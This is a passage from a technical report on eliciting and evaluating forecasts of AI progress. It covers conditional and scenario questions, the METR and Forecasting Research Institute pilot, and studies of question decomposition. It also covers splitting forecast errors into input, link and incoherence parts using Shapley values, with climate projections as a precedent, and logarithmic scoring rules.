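where $C$ is the copula. It lets an analyst keep a lopsided forecast of compute and a symmetrical one of algorithms and still link them. The analyst has to choose a family of copulas, however, and the forecaster must still supply the strength of the dependence. The usual choice is the Gaussian copula, which needs only a correlation and which makes joint extremes rare. With a correlation of 0.5, if compute lands in its lowest 1%, the chance that algorithmic progress lands in its own lowest 1% is only about 13%. Someone who fears a war that cuts off the supply of chips, and with it the experiments behind new algorithms,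 may consider that far too low.

A forecaster who has a model can simulate it thousands of times. The model's structure then determines how the quantities depend on each other, and keeping only the runs with low compute, for example, gives a forecast conditional on low compute. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes models in which the share of AI research tasks that AI has automated affects how much effort goes into further research. Better AI is therefore correlated with faster algorithmic progress in these models, without the forecaster having to specify the correlation. But few forecasters have such a model, and those who do may not believe its output, as Epoch AI's researchers warned about theirs.

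### Scenarios

Forecasters can also be given a few scenarios described in words and asked for the probability of each and for the headline forecast within each. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) did this on a large scale. Its headline quantities were economic, such as growth in gross domestic product (GDP), and AI progress was the input, whereas in a capability forecast AI progress is the headline. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the work, which has the same title, gives the sample as 69 leading economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy organisations, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public.

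Respondents forecast the American economy in 2030 and 2050, first without assuming any scenario for AI, then assuming slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the rapid one, it surpasses humans at most mental and physical tasks. Respondents also gave each scenario a probability, and economists on average gave moderate and rapid progress a combined 61.4%. The median respondent in every group expected GDP to grow by 2.5% a year when no scenario was assumed, while economists forecast 3.5% under rapid progress.

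Because the survey separated the scenarios from their effects, Karger and colleagues could look for the source of the experts' disagreement. For long-run outcomes, they attribute most of it to different beliefs about the link, which here is what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less to different beliefs about how fast AI will improve.

Questions about three scenarios are much easier to answer than a grid of numbers, and each scenario can contain inputs that belong together, but the scenarios are vague. Karger and colleagues told respondents that AI might progress slowly in some areas and moderately in others, and asked them to choose the scenario that fitted best on balance. The "rapid" scenario also has no upper limit, so one economist may picture AI that is slightly better than people at most tasks while another pictures AI that is vastly better. If they then forecast different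 growth rates, the analysis counts the difference as disagreement about the link between AI progress and growth, even though some of it is disagreement about AI progress within the scenario. The finding is probably right in direction, but the share of disagreement attributed to the link is probably somewhat too high.

### How the questions multiply

To replace the forecast inputs with the actual ones, an analyst needs to know what headline the forecaster would have given for the actual combination of all of them. The thorough way to find out is to ask about every combination of low, middle and high values. With $k$ inputs there are $3^k$ combinations, and three percentiles for each. Adding three percentiles for the headline and three for every input gives

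$$3 + 3k + 3^{k+1}$$

questions. For four inputs that is 258. At one minute per question it takes more than four hours, and at the 20 minutes per question of the longer survey by McCaslin and colleagues, 86 hours.

Most of those questions concern combinations of inputs. In a shorter version, the forecaster gives only the median headline as one input varies at a time and the others stay at their middle values. This takes $2k + 1$ questions. Asking about dependence between each pair of inputs adds $k(k-1)/2$ more questions.

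| Number of inputs | Every combination | One input at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36 | 15 |
| 3 | 93 | 22 |
| 4 | 258 | 30 |
| 5 | 747 | 39 |

The shorter version assumes that the effects of the inputs add up. But a forecaster may think that better algorithms help little without the compute to exploit them, and varying one input at a time will miss this interaction. One extra question, asking for the headline if every input turns out high, shows whether this is a problem. If the headline changes by about the sum of the separate effects, the rest of the grid would have added little.

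*Choosing the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting* (1997) studies the related problem of how the number of suppositions affects the precision of a forecast made by averaging over them. The effect depends on how informative the suppositions are and how precisely people can answer under each one. Asking about more cases therefore helps only while the forecaster has distinct beliefs about them. Few people can say, for example, how a benchmark score would differ between the 40th and 60th percentiles of training compute.

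Another way to save time is to give different questions to different people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* covered 39 tasks but asked each respondent about only four, and every task still received about 250 estimates. Splitting up combinations of inputs in the same way would show a group's average link between inputs and headline without taking much of anyone's time. It would not show the link for each person, so it couldn't explain why a particular forecaster missed.

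### The pilot by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute

In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute tried conditional questions on a forecast of AI progress. Eight people with experience in forecasting AI and ten superforecasters took part. The headline was the probability of a threefold acceleration, meaning that effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

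To compare an earlier model with a later one in effective compute, participants had to assume that a team had about three months to adapt the earlier model's algorithms to the larger scale. They also needed a way to tell when two models perform equally well. Older research judged performance by how well a model predicts text, but that measure doesn't capture what post-training adds. METR therefore asked participants to imagine a panel of experts judging the relative economic value of the two models.

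The word "threefold" is easy to misread here. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, as in the worked example near the start of this report, it grows about 11 million-fold in six years. To fit that growth into two years, effective compute must grow about 3,400-fold a year. A participant who simply tripled the yearly factor would assume growth of 45-fold a year, or about 2,000-fold in two years, and so would be forecasting a far smaller increase.

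The experts' median probability of the acceleration was 20%, and the superforecasters' was 8%. Participants also forecast some components, and thought a rapid acceleration was unlikely in physical compute and most likely in post-training.

Participants then forecast the acceleration again, assuming that AI systems had achieved various results in AI research. For the case where AI did better than human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the median forecasts were 20.5% for experts and 18% for superforecasters. Assuming results above human level on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks, hardly changed anyone's forecast, because many participants already expected AI to reach that level by 2027. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the expert participants thought the acceleration was more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much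 more sceptical.

METR concludes that seeing how AI performs on month-long projects would resolve most of the disagreement about acceleration, but the numbers support a narrower reading because nearly all the movement came from the superforecasters. A single person who gave the experts' median answers, 20% and 20.5%, would have to be almost certain that AI will beat humans at such projects, or think that this hardly matters for acceleration. Medians across eight people need not match any one person's beliefs, so the figures don't show that the experts were incoherent, and an analyst would need each person's full set of answers to check. METR itself calls some of the combined figures fragile, since participants differed by several orders of magnitude on several questions.

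Participants' written explanations also suggested that they had understood the concepts differently, including in a second set of questions about extreme events, such as world energy consumption doubling or halving within a year. The experts' median probability was above 18% for every such event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Supposing a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration in AI progress did not close the gap. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that artificial general intelligence had arrived, while the superforecasters were split on this. The two groups were therefore partly answering different questions, and the gap may not reflect only a disagreement about the effects of AI progress. One remedy is to have forecasters restate the supposition in numbers before they use it. Anyone who writes "45-fold a year" can then correct the misunderstanding before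 making a forecast.

When something forecasters were asked to suppose comes true, one can also check whether they change their minds as they said they would. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes an attempt to do this. Active Site was running a randomised trial of whether language models help novices with molecular biology in a laboratory. The institute asked superforecasters and experts to predict the result, and to state beforehand how different results would change their forecasts of biological risk. Their risk forecasts converged after they had learned the result and seen one another's forecasts, so the convergence doesn't show how much the trial alone moved them. A cleaner test would reveal the result, collect new forecasts, and only then share the other participants' answers.

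### Asking what half of an input would do

A simpler way to ask about the link is to ask how much the outcome would change if one input changed. AI Impacts includes such a question in its surveys of AI researchers, though many respondents to the 2023 round seemed to have misunderstood it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* lists five inputs: researcher effort, the fall in the cost of computing, work on training datasets, funding, and progress in algorithms. On average, respondents thought that halving researcher effort or algorithmic progress would have slowed AI the least. They considered all five inputs substantial, however, and the survey team noted that the fairly even answers count against the common view that cheap computing is the main driver of progress.

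Applying the same question to the effective-compute formula reverses the respondents' ranking, making algorithms matter more than the cost of computing. In the example with 15-fold yearly growth, algorithms contribute a factor of 3. On a logarithmic scale, halving that contribution lowers the growth of effective compute by about 20%. The compute that a dollar buys grows about 1.5-fold a year, and halving that growth in the same way, with spending unchanged, lowers the growth of effective compute by only 7 or 8%.

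The respondents may have had a better link in mind. Cheaper computing encourages companies to spend more and lets researchers run more experiments, so a smaller fall in its cost would have reduced the other inputs too. The question did not say whether to hold those inputs fixed. It also halved the inputs in different ways. Respondents had to imagine the cost of computing falling half as far on a logarithmic scale, but half as much of each other input. It's hard to know what half as much algorithmic progress means, whereas half as many researchers is easy to picture. These ambiguities make the ranking poor evidence of what respondents believed.

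The idea is still useful for a forecast, with a question such as "Suppose the largest training run by the end of 2028 uses half the compute of your median forecast, and everything else goes as you expect. What would your median score be?" If the answer is three points below the original median, the forecaster's link between compute and score has a slope of three points per halving of compute. A run with a quarter of the expected compute should lower the median score by about six points, provided the link is close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale. This method takes one question per input instead of two, and a practice question with a known answer would catch people who misread it.

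### Whether the questions change the answer

Researchers have long studied what happens when people split an estimate into parts. Most hoped that splitting would improve accuracy, but their experiments also show how much it changes the answer.

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, randomly divided 151 students into two groups. One group estimated quantities directly, such as how many pounds of tobacco the United States produced in 1969. The other estimated the parts needed to calculate each quantity, such as the population, the share of people who smoked, how much they smoked and how many cigarettes a pound of tobacco makes. On the tobacco question, 64% of the direct estimates were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of the estimates calculated from parts. The students who estimated parts did worse on only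 one of 13 comparisons and significantly better on nine. They gained most on the hardest questions and almost nothing on the easiest, which asked for the number of families in the country.

MacGregor and Armstrong later found that splitting an estimate can also make it less accurate. They gave ten problems to 280 people, again dividing the people at random. The table shows the typical factor by which estimates were wrong for five of the problems.

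| Quantity | Direct estimate | Estimate from parts |
|---|---|---|
| US car accidents per year | 93 | 1.9 |
| World wheat production in bushels | 46 | 6.9 |
| Circulation of the magazine *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11 |
| US bank failures | 10 | 20 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 4.9 | 47 |

Estimating the parts improved the estimates for five of the six quantities in the millions or billions, but worsened them for three of the four smaller ones. The immigration estimates got worse because people were as unsure about the parts as about the total, and multiplying the parts compounded their mistakes. MacGregor and Armstrong conclude that splitting helps when the total is very large and uncertain, the parts are easier to estimate, and errors in the parts do not tend to go in the same direction. For example, if two parts are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high.

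A benchmark score fits these conditions poorly. It lies between 0 and 100, so it isn't an extreme number. Algorithmic progress, the input that accounts for most of the uncertainty, is harder to estimate than the score itself. And errors in estimating AI inputs probably go in the same direction, since someone who underestimates the AI boom will underestimate both spending and progress. Growth in effective compute is more promising because it runs into the millions. On this evidence, asking for inputs might improve a forecast of effective compute but leave a forecast of a benchmark score no better or slightly worse.

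Those experiments mostly concerned single best guesses. Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993), in *Divide and conquer?*, asked for percentiles, as the protocol here does. Some people gave five percentiles directly for quantities that the experimenters had looked up in an almanac. Others gave percentiles for parts that the experimenters had chosen, and a third group chose their own parts. Splitting made no significant difference to the accuracy of the medians or to how well the ranges matched the outcomes, but people who estimated directly tended to be too low, and people who estimated parts tended to be too high. MacGregor and Armstrong add that participants found the parts easier to estimate than the whole, so finding the parts easier doesn't guarantee a better answer.

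The reversed bias is more troubling for tracing errors than the lack of improvement. If forecasters of AI compute and algorithms behaved the same way, a survey that asked about inputs first would get headline forecasts that were too high, and an analyst would look for the beliefs that caused the excess. But the same people would have given forecasts that were too low if asked only for the headline.

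Step 3 of the protocol resembles another experiment more closely. In *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996), graduate business students answered 32 general knowledge questions, either directly or through a related event. In the second case they gave the probability of the answer if the event was true and if it was false, and the experimenters combined these mathematically. The combined probabilities were more accurate than the direct ones and also more consistent when students repeated the questionnaire. Averaging explains part of the gain. If each conditional answer contains an independent random error as large as that of a direct answer, averaging three of them with weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 reduces the random error to about 58% of its former size:

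$$\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.4^2 + 0.3^2} \approx 0.58.$$

Errors in the weights cancel some of the benefit. *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* derives a general expression for the random error of such combinations. However, averaging does not remove a bias that all the conditional answers share, and AI forecasters may well have such a bias.

*The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak* quotes a 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues, who found that only a handful of studies had compared forecasts built from parts with those of a control group. In one, people extended a series of figures more accurately when they estimated the trend, the seasonal pattern and the random variation separately. In another, it helped to estimate the effects of several simultaneous events one by one. Lawrence and colleagues also warn that splitting a forecast can make it less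 accurate when the parts are less familiar than the whole, or when the extra questions tire people out. Fatigue is a real danger with 258 questions, and perhaps even with 30. A reader commented below the post that people who split a forecast also spend more time thinking about it, so an improvement may come from the extra effort.

Earlier questions may affect later answers in AI forecasting surveys. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, one group of respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. Another group, asked about every occupation instead of every task, put the date at 2116. The two events are nearly the same, but the second group had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers. The survey team suggests that thinking through specific examples may have shifted their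 expectations. The wording of the questions also differed, so the gap of about 70 years may have other causes.

### A group asked only for the headline

Asking for the headline first only partly protects it from the influence of the input questions. Forecasters who know that questions about compute are coming may think about compute before they answer. In an annual survey of the same forecasters, everyone giving a headline in the second year has already answered the input questions in the first. Asking for the headline first can also distort the inputs, if forecasters choose them to fit the headline they have just given.

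Comparing a forecaster's first and revised headline forecasts also doesn't isolate the effect of the input questions, because people often change an answer when they look at it again. If the average forecast rises from 65% to 70% after the input questions, some or all of that rise might have happened anyway if the forecasters had spent half an hour thinking about anything relevant.

To separate these effects, the organisers need to assign forecasters at random to two groups. One group goes through the full protocol. The other gives the headline, spends the same time on it without any prompts about inputs, and then revises it. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in knowledge and optimism, and equal time controls for extra effort. If the revised headlines then differ by more than chance would explain, the difference is the effect of the input questions. If the first headlines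 also differ by more than chance would explain, the forecasters in the first group were probably anticipating those questions.

If the revised headlines match as well, an analyst can treat the first group's forecasts as typical of what such people predict without being asked for inputs. If they differ, the diagnosis applies only to forecasts that people make after working through inputs. The diagnosis may still be useful, especially if those forecasts are more accurate, but it won't explain the errors of ordinary forecasts.

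Such a comparison needs more people than most expert surveys have. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between the groups, at the usual 5% significance level, requires about 63 people per group. If the 18 participants of the METR pilot were split into two groups of nine, the difference would have to be about 1.3 standard deviations to have the same chance of being detected. A cheaper arrangement is to recruit a large group of capable generalists for the randomised comparison and run the full protocol with a few experts. This assumes that the questions affect generalists and experts in the same way. Experts may already have thought about the inputs, in which case the questions would probably change their answers less.

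## Splitting a miss into its parts

When the deadline arrives, an analyst needs four numbers for each forecaster: the outcome, the headline they stated, and the headlines that their link gives for the inputs they forecast and for the inputs that actually occurred. Call the outcome $y$, the stated headline $h$, the forecast inputs $x$, the actual inputs $x^*$ and the link $L$. The miss is the outcome minus the stated headline. Subtracting $L(x^*)$ and adding it back changes nothing, and neither does doing the same with $L(x)$, so

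$$y - h = \underbrace{y - L(x^*)}_{\text{link error and chance}} + \underbrace{L(x^*) - L(x)}_{\text{input error}} + \underbrace{L(x) - h}_{\text{incoherence}}.$$

This split is algebra, so it holds however accurate the link is. A positive part made the forecast too low, and a negative part made it too high. The first part includes both link error and chance.

Suppose a forecaster predicts how many points the top score on a capability index will gain by some date. They believe each order of magnitude (OOM, a factor of ten) of effective compute adds 10 points. They expect effective compute to grow by 1.0 OOM, which implies a gain of 10 points, but their headline forecast is 8. Effective compute then grows by 1.6 OOM, and the top score gains 17 points. The forecaster's link between compute and score implies a gain of 16 for that much growth.

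| Part | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Link error and chance | 17 − 16 | 1 |
| Input error | 16 − 10 | 6 |
| Incoherence | 10 − 8 | 2 |
| Whole miss | 17 − 8 | 9 |

Two-thirds of the miss comes from the forecaster expecting too little effective compute. The link predicted well, and the forecaster would have done slightly better by using its result instead of lowering the headline forecast to 8.

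Incoherence can also make a forecast more accurate. If the same forecaster had stated 12, the miss would have been 5, made up of 1, 6 and −2. Perhaps they suspected their compute figure was too low and adjusted the headline forecast without changing the input.

Now suppose the index gains only 10 points, with everything else as in the table. The headline implied by the forecaster's beliefs was 10, exactly right, but the split is −6 for link error, 6 for input error and 2 for incoherence. Effective compute grew much more than the forecaster expected, each OOM raised the index by much less than they expected, and the two mistakes cancelled. Someone who checked only the implied headline would think this forecaster had understood AI progress very well. If they correctly forecast 1.6 OOM next time and keep the same link, they will predict a gain of 16 points, and the index will probably gain about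 10.

When errors cancel, percentages of the miss stop making sense. Here the input error is 6 points and the miss is 2, so the input error is 300% of the miss. Reporting each part in points, with its sign, is safer.

### Forecast inputs and actual inputs

Econometricians make the same comparison under other names. *Forecasting with regression*, a textbook section, distinguishes ex-ante forecasts, which use only information available at the time, from ex-post forecasts, which use the actual values of the inputs. In the notation above, these are $L(x)$ and $L(x^*)$. The error came from the inputs if the ex-post forecast is much better, and probably from the model if both forecasts are poor.

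The textbook adds that the model must not be estimated on data from the period it forecasts. For a survey, this means recording the link before the outcome is known. If an interviewer asks in 2029 what score the forecaster would have expected from the compute of 2028, the forecaster already knows the score, and the link error will look smaller than it was. Answers given in advance won't usually include the exact input that occurred, but the analyst can interpolate. If a forecaster said 10 points for 1.0 OOM and 18 points for 1.8 OOM, linear interpolation gives 16 points for 1.6 OOM.

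The ECB (2024), the euro area's central bank, splits its own errors in this way. Its staff take future oil and gas prices from the markets and feed them into models of inflation, so they can calculate how much of a miss came from wrong prices. Between late 2001 and 2019, wrong oil-price assumptions explained a median of about 90% of the error in forecasts of energy inflation one quarter ahead. Between 2020 and 2023, they explained only about 40%. Wrong assumptions about gas prices account for part of the change. But even with the correct prices for both fuels, the models would have predicted far too little energy inflation in 2022 and far too much in early 2023. To explain these remaining errors, the ECB points to the complicated way suppliers set household energy prices, government support measures, and the possibility that very large price shocks have disproportionate effects.

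A link can therefore hold for eighteen years and then fail when the inputs move outside their usual range. Training compute exceeds its past range every year, so a good track record is less reassuring for a link between compute and capability than it was for the link between oil prices and inflation.

The split also depends on how well analysts can measure the actual inputs. In the table's example, suppose we know only that effective compute grew by between 1.3 and 1.9 OOM. If it grew by 1.3, input error is 3 points and link error is 4, but if it grew by 1.9, input error is 9 and link error is −2. Any mistake in measuring the inputs shifts points from one of these parts to the other without changing their sum. Incoherence stays at 2 because it depends only on the forecaster's answers, so it is the only part an analyst can calculate as soon as the survey closes.

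### Splitting products in logarithms

Effective compute is the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, which makes it awkward to say how much of the input error came from each. Suppose the forecaster expected training compute to grow 5-fold and algorithms to become twice as efficient, so that effective compute would grow 10-fold, or 1.0 OOM. Compute actually grew 10-fold and algorithms became four times as efficient, so effective compute grew 40-fold, or 1.6 OOM.

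Both inputs were too low by a factor of two, and a sensible method should blame them equally. Subtracting multiples doesn't do that. Correcting compute raises the forecast from 10 to 20, a difference of 10, and then correcting algorithms raises it from 20 to 40, a difference of 20. If the analyst corrects algorithms before compute, the blame is reversed. In logarithms the difficulty disappears:

$$\log_{10}\frac{40}{10} = \log_{10}\frac{10}{5} + \log_{10}\frac{4}{2} \approx 0.3 + 0.3.$$

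Each input contributes 0.3 OOM in either order, and at 10 points per OOM each contributes 3 of the 6 points of input error.

Sometimes the headline belongs on a logarithmic scale as well. Whitfill and colleagues argue that the link from effective compute to time horizon is a power law. With time horizon $Y$, algorithms $A$ and compute $C$ as before, this gives

$$\log Y = \alpha + \gamma \log A + \gamma \log C.$$

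Under this link, a forecaster who predicted a horizon of 4 hours when the outcome was 16 was wrong by a factor of four, and the logarithms of the separate errors add up to the logarithm of four. In the two model families tested, one shared slope $\gamma$ accounted for about 91% of the variation left after allowing for differences between models and benchmarks. Correcting for the fact that the larger Llama models were trained on no more text than the smaller ones raised the figure to 95%. The fit is good, but it comes from only 30 data points.

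Logarithms help only if the quantities multiply. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this on small language models by adding improvements to an older design, separately and then together. Multiplying the separate gains gave a predicted compute saving of 21.7 times for the modern design, but the measured saving was 7.9 times, a difference of 0.44 OOM. In the index example, an analyst who estimated the actual algorithmic gain by multiplying separate gains like these would assign more than 4 points to the wrong part of the miss.

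### When the order of correction matters

A benchmark score can't rise above 100%, so the link to it has to flatten out. Take a forecaster whose link is

$$\text{score} = \frac{100}{1 + 10^{-z}},$$

where $z$ is effective compute in OOM above the level at which they expect a score of 50. They forecast $z = 0$, and so a score of 50. Training compute then comes in 1 OOM above their forecast and algorithms come in half an OOM above it. At $z = 1.5$ the link gives 97, which makes the input error 47 points. The table shows how those points divide between the two inputs.

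| Order of correction | Points due to compute | Points due to algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Compute, then algorithms | 41 | 6 |
| Algorithms, then compute | 21 | 26 |
| Average of the two orders | 31 | 16 |

The input the analyst corrects first appears to account for the steep part of the curve, and the other for only the flat part near the top. In this example, the order determines which input looks like the bigger problem. For a similar reason, the separate effects of two corrections to Ajeya Cotra's forecast of transformative AI don't sum to their combined effect.

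The averages in the table's last row are Shapley values. They come from game theory, where they divide the winnings of a team among its players. An input's Shapley value is the change it makes to the headline when the analyst replaces its forecast value with the actual one, averaged over every order in which the replacements could happen. For two inputs, compute $c$ and algorithms $a$, with stars for actual values, the share of compute is

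$$S_c = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[L(c^*, a) - L(c, a)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[L(c^*, a^*) - L(c, a^*)\big].$$

The formula for the algorithms' share, $S_a$, is the same with the two inputs swapped, and the two shares add up to the whole input error. With $n$ inputs, the calculation evaluates the link at $2^n$ combinations of forecast and actual values, or 16 for four inputs.

*A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition* (Audoly, McGee and colleagues, 2025) lists four conditions that only this method satisfies together. The shares must add up to the total. They must not depend on the order of the inputs. An input that never affects the result must get a share of zero. If the function is a sum of two others, each input's share must be the sum of its shares in those two.

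These conditions are reasonable, but they are a convention about what is fair. Under this convention, if part of the headline depends on two inputs acting together, each gets half of that part. Suppose a capability appears only if compute and algorithms both beat the forecast, and both do. Compute then gets half the credit. If the analyst instead lists algorithms as two inputs, say model design and data selection, and all three inputs are necessary, compute's share falls to a third, even though neither the world nor the forecast has changed. The analyst can avoid this by treating the two algorithmic inputs as a single group, which Audoly and colleagues also describe.

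There is also a case for using a single order instead of averaging. If extra compute allows more of the experiments that produce better algorithms, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, then it makes sense to correct compute before algorithms. I would show the result for each order alongside the average. If compute is the larger error in every order, the choice of convention hardly matters. In the table above, compute is not the larger error in every order, so readers should see how the choice affects the result.

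Researchers who study AI progress have used Shapley values to divide credit among its causes. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) attributes 30 to 55% of the improvement in image recognition to more computing power. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) attributes 60 to 95% of the improvement in predicting text to larger models and datasets, and 5 to 40% to better algorithms. The split depends on which models are compared. Algorithms get about 41% of the credit for the improvement from a 2012 network to a 2016 one, but only about 5% from an early transformer in 2018 to GPT-2 in 2019. The split of a forecasting error could vary just as much with the forecast's starting date.

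The three-part identity also contains a choice of order between the link and the inputs. It values the error in the inputs with the forecaster's own link, but one could use the true link instead if it were known. In the case where errors cancelled, effective compute grew by 1.6 OOM and the index gained 10 points. If the true link is a straight line from zero and chance played no part, each OOM is worth 6.25 points. At that rate, the extra 0.6 OOM accounts for 3.75 points of input error instead of 6, and link error shrinks to −3.75. But this version requires knowing what the index would have gained if effective compute had grown by only 1.0 OOM, which nobody observed, whereas the forecaster's link is on record.

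When the link is curved, putting average inputs through it can also make a coherent forecaster look incoherent. Suppose a forecaster with the S-shaped link thinks $z$ is equally likely to be 0 or 2. The scores would be 50 and 99, so their average forecast is about 75, but the link gives 91 for the average $z$ of 1. An analyst who compared the two would wrongly find 16 points of incoherence. Medians are safer because, with one input and a link that only rises, the median headline is exactly what the link gives for the median input. With several inputs, it is usually close.

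### Past projections of global warming

The best precedent for this kind of diagnosis comes from climate science. A projection of global temperature (the headline) depends on a forecast of radiative forcing (the input) and a physical model of how the climate responds to it (the link). Radiative forcing is the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other influences.

Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, examined 17 projections that scientists had published between 1970 and 2001. They first compared projected with observed warming from the date of publication to 2017, or to the end of the projection if that came earlier. Then they compared how much warming went with a given amount of forcing. For this they used a measure called the implied transient climate response,

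$$\text{TCR}_{\text{implied}} = F_{2\times}\,\frac{\Delta T}{\Delta F},$$

where $\Delta T$ is the change in temperature, $\Delta F$ the change in forcing due to human activity, and $F_{2\times}$ the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide, 3.7 watts per square metre. This is the slope of the link, scaled to a doubling. Comparing slopes has much the same effect as running each old model again with the actual forcing, and it works for models that no one can run any more.

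Ten of the 17 projections were consistent with observations on temperature alone, meaning that the 95% interval for the difference included zero. Fourteen were consistent on the implied response, which accounts for forcing. Five projections that had failed on temperature passed on this measure, and one that had passed failed.

The best-known case is the projection that James Hansen's team published in 1988, which became famous through testimony to the US Congress. Its middle scenario, B, projected about 54% more warming than occurred. Forcing in that scenario grew 27% faster than the best estimate of actual forcing, mostly because the team expected too much methane and too many halocarbons, a group of industrial gases. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 leaves a factor of about 1.2 for the physics, chance and measurement, so on a logarithmic scale, input error accounts for a little over half of the overestimate.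 The remaining factor is within the uncertainty, and some of it arises because the models give air temperatures everywhere while the observations use sea temperatures over the oceans, which makes the models look about 7% too warm.

J. M. Mitchell's 1970 projection is a real example of cancelling errors. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting no change, it scored 0.91 for its temperature trend but only 0.41 for warming per unit of forcing. Like several models of its time, it assumed that the atmosphere adjusts to new forcing at once and so ignored the heat that the oceans absorb, which made the response too strong. It also left out every influence except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too weak. Because these errors offset each other, the projected temperatures were nearly right.

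The rise from 10 to 14 needs some care before it is taken as strong support for the physics. The average score across the 17 projections was 0.69 on both measures, so correcting for forcing did not make the typical projection more accurate. Estimates of actual forcing are uncertain, so using them widens the intervals and makes it easier for a projection to count as consistent. According to RealClimate, a climate science website, the right way to correct for forcing also isn't obvious, partly because different kinds of forcing have different effects. The clearest evidence comes from individual cases such as Hansen's scenarios A and B, whose scores rose from 0.38 to 0.81 and from 0.48 to 0.79.

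The method doesn't work for Hansen's third scenario, C, which failed on the implied response even though it came from the same model as the two that passed. Forcing in that scenario stays roughly constant after 2000, but the climate responds with a delay, so dividing the warming by the change in forcing gives too high a figure. AI has a similar delay. If compute stopped growing tomorrow, companies would still release models they were already training, and an analyst who matched this year's scores with this year's compute would overestimate the effect of compute. Whitfill and colleagues note that their model leaves out this delay.

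### Why AI has no link as settled

Hausfather and colleagues could calculate slopes for projections nearly fifty years old because physical theory gives a reason to expect warming to rise roughly in line with forcing, as long as forcing changes slowly. AI forecasters have scaling laws instead. These have held across six orders of magnitude of model size, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but they are regularities in past data and may fail at larger scales. They also describe technical measures of performance, which need not match what users value. OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though the model's technical improvements followed the scaling laws.

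The step from compute to benchmark scores is also disputed. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that benchmark accuracy follows training compute predictably and offers a simple law for it. Zhang and colleagues stress how much scores differ among models trained with similar compute. Both can be right. A developer who changes only the scale of its own training may see a smooth curve, while forecasters, who are usually outsiders comparing models from many developers, see scattered points.

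Gundlach's team found a further problem, which affects both the inputs and the link. Most of the improvements they tested helped by about the same factor at every scale, but the benefit of switching from the LSTM to the transformer grew with compute. They extrapolate that this switch and a better balance between model size and data together account for 88% of the efficiency gains they could explain up to 2023, measured in logarithms. The extrapolation is a long one, because their experiments used models of at most 29 million parameters. If it holds, a forecaster who gets compute wrong will also get algorithmic gains wrong, even with no mistaken beliefs about algorithms. They add that progress can look exponential when measured against one older algorithm and zero against another, so two analysts with different reference points would disagree about the input's actual value even with perfect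 data.

An analyst can still use the identity, which needs only the link that the forecaster stated. It is harder to apply to published forecasts that include no link. For an old climate projection, the analyst can calculate the slope from the projected forcing and temperature, but for an AI forecast that gives only one compute figure and one date, they have to borrow a link from someone else. Some of the error they attribute to the forecaster may then come from the borrowed link.

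## Scoring a joint forecast

Splitting a miss into its parts uses only each forecaster's point estimates, so it treats someone who expected "10 points, give or take 1" the same as someone who expected "10 points, give or take 10". If the outcome is 17 points, only the first was badly wrong. Scoring the whole probability distribution accounts for this difference, and the logarithmic score also splits into one part for the inputs and another for the link.

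### The logarithmic score

A scoring rule turns a probability forecast and an outcome into a number. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the distribution they believe. The rule is strictly proper if every other answer has a worse expected score.

The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Suppose someone believes that a model has a 70% chance of passing some threshold. If they say so, their expected score is

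$$0.7 \ln 0.7 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 \approx -0.61.$$

A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance of happening has an expected log score of −0.61 if they report 70%, −0.76 if they report 90%, and −0.69 if they report 50%. A rule that sets the score equal to the probability given to the actual outcome isn't proper, because the same forecaster would average 0.58 by reporting 70% but 0.70 by reporting 100%.

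For a quantity such as a benchmark score, we use probability density instead of probability. Density is probability per unit, so it can exceed 1 and its logarithm can be positive. Higher scores are better here, but *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) follows most recent work in putting a minus sign in front of the logarithm, which turns the score into a penalty without changing how it ranks forecasts.

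### Separating the input from the link

Let $x$ be an input and $y$ the headline. The density of both together is the density of the input times the density of the headline given that input, $p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$. Taking logarithms gives the chain rule:

$$\log p(x, y) = \underbrace{\log p(x)}_{\text{input part}} + \underbrace{\log p(y \mid x)}_{\text{link part}}.$$

The input part scores the forecast of the input. The link part scores the headline distribution that the forecaster gave in advance for the input that occurred.

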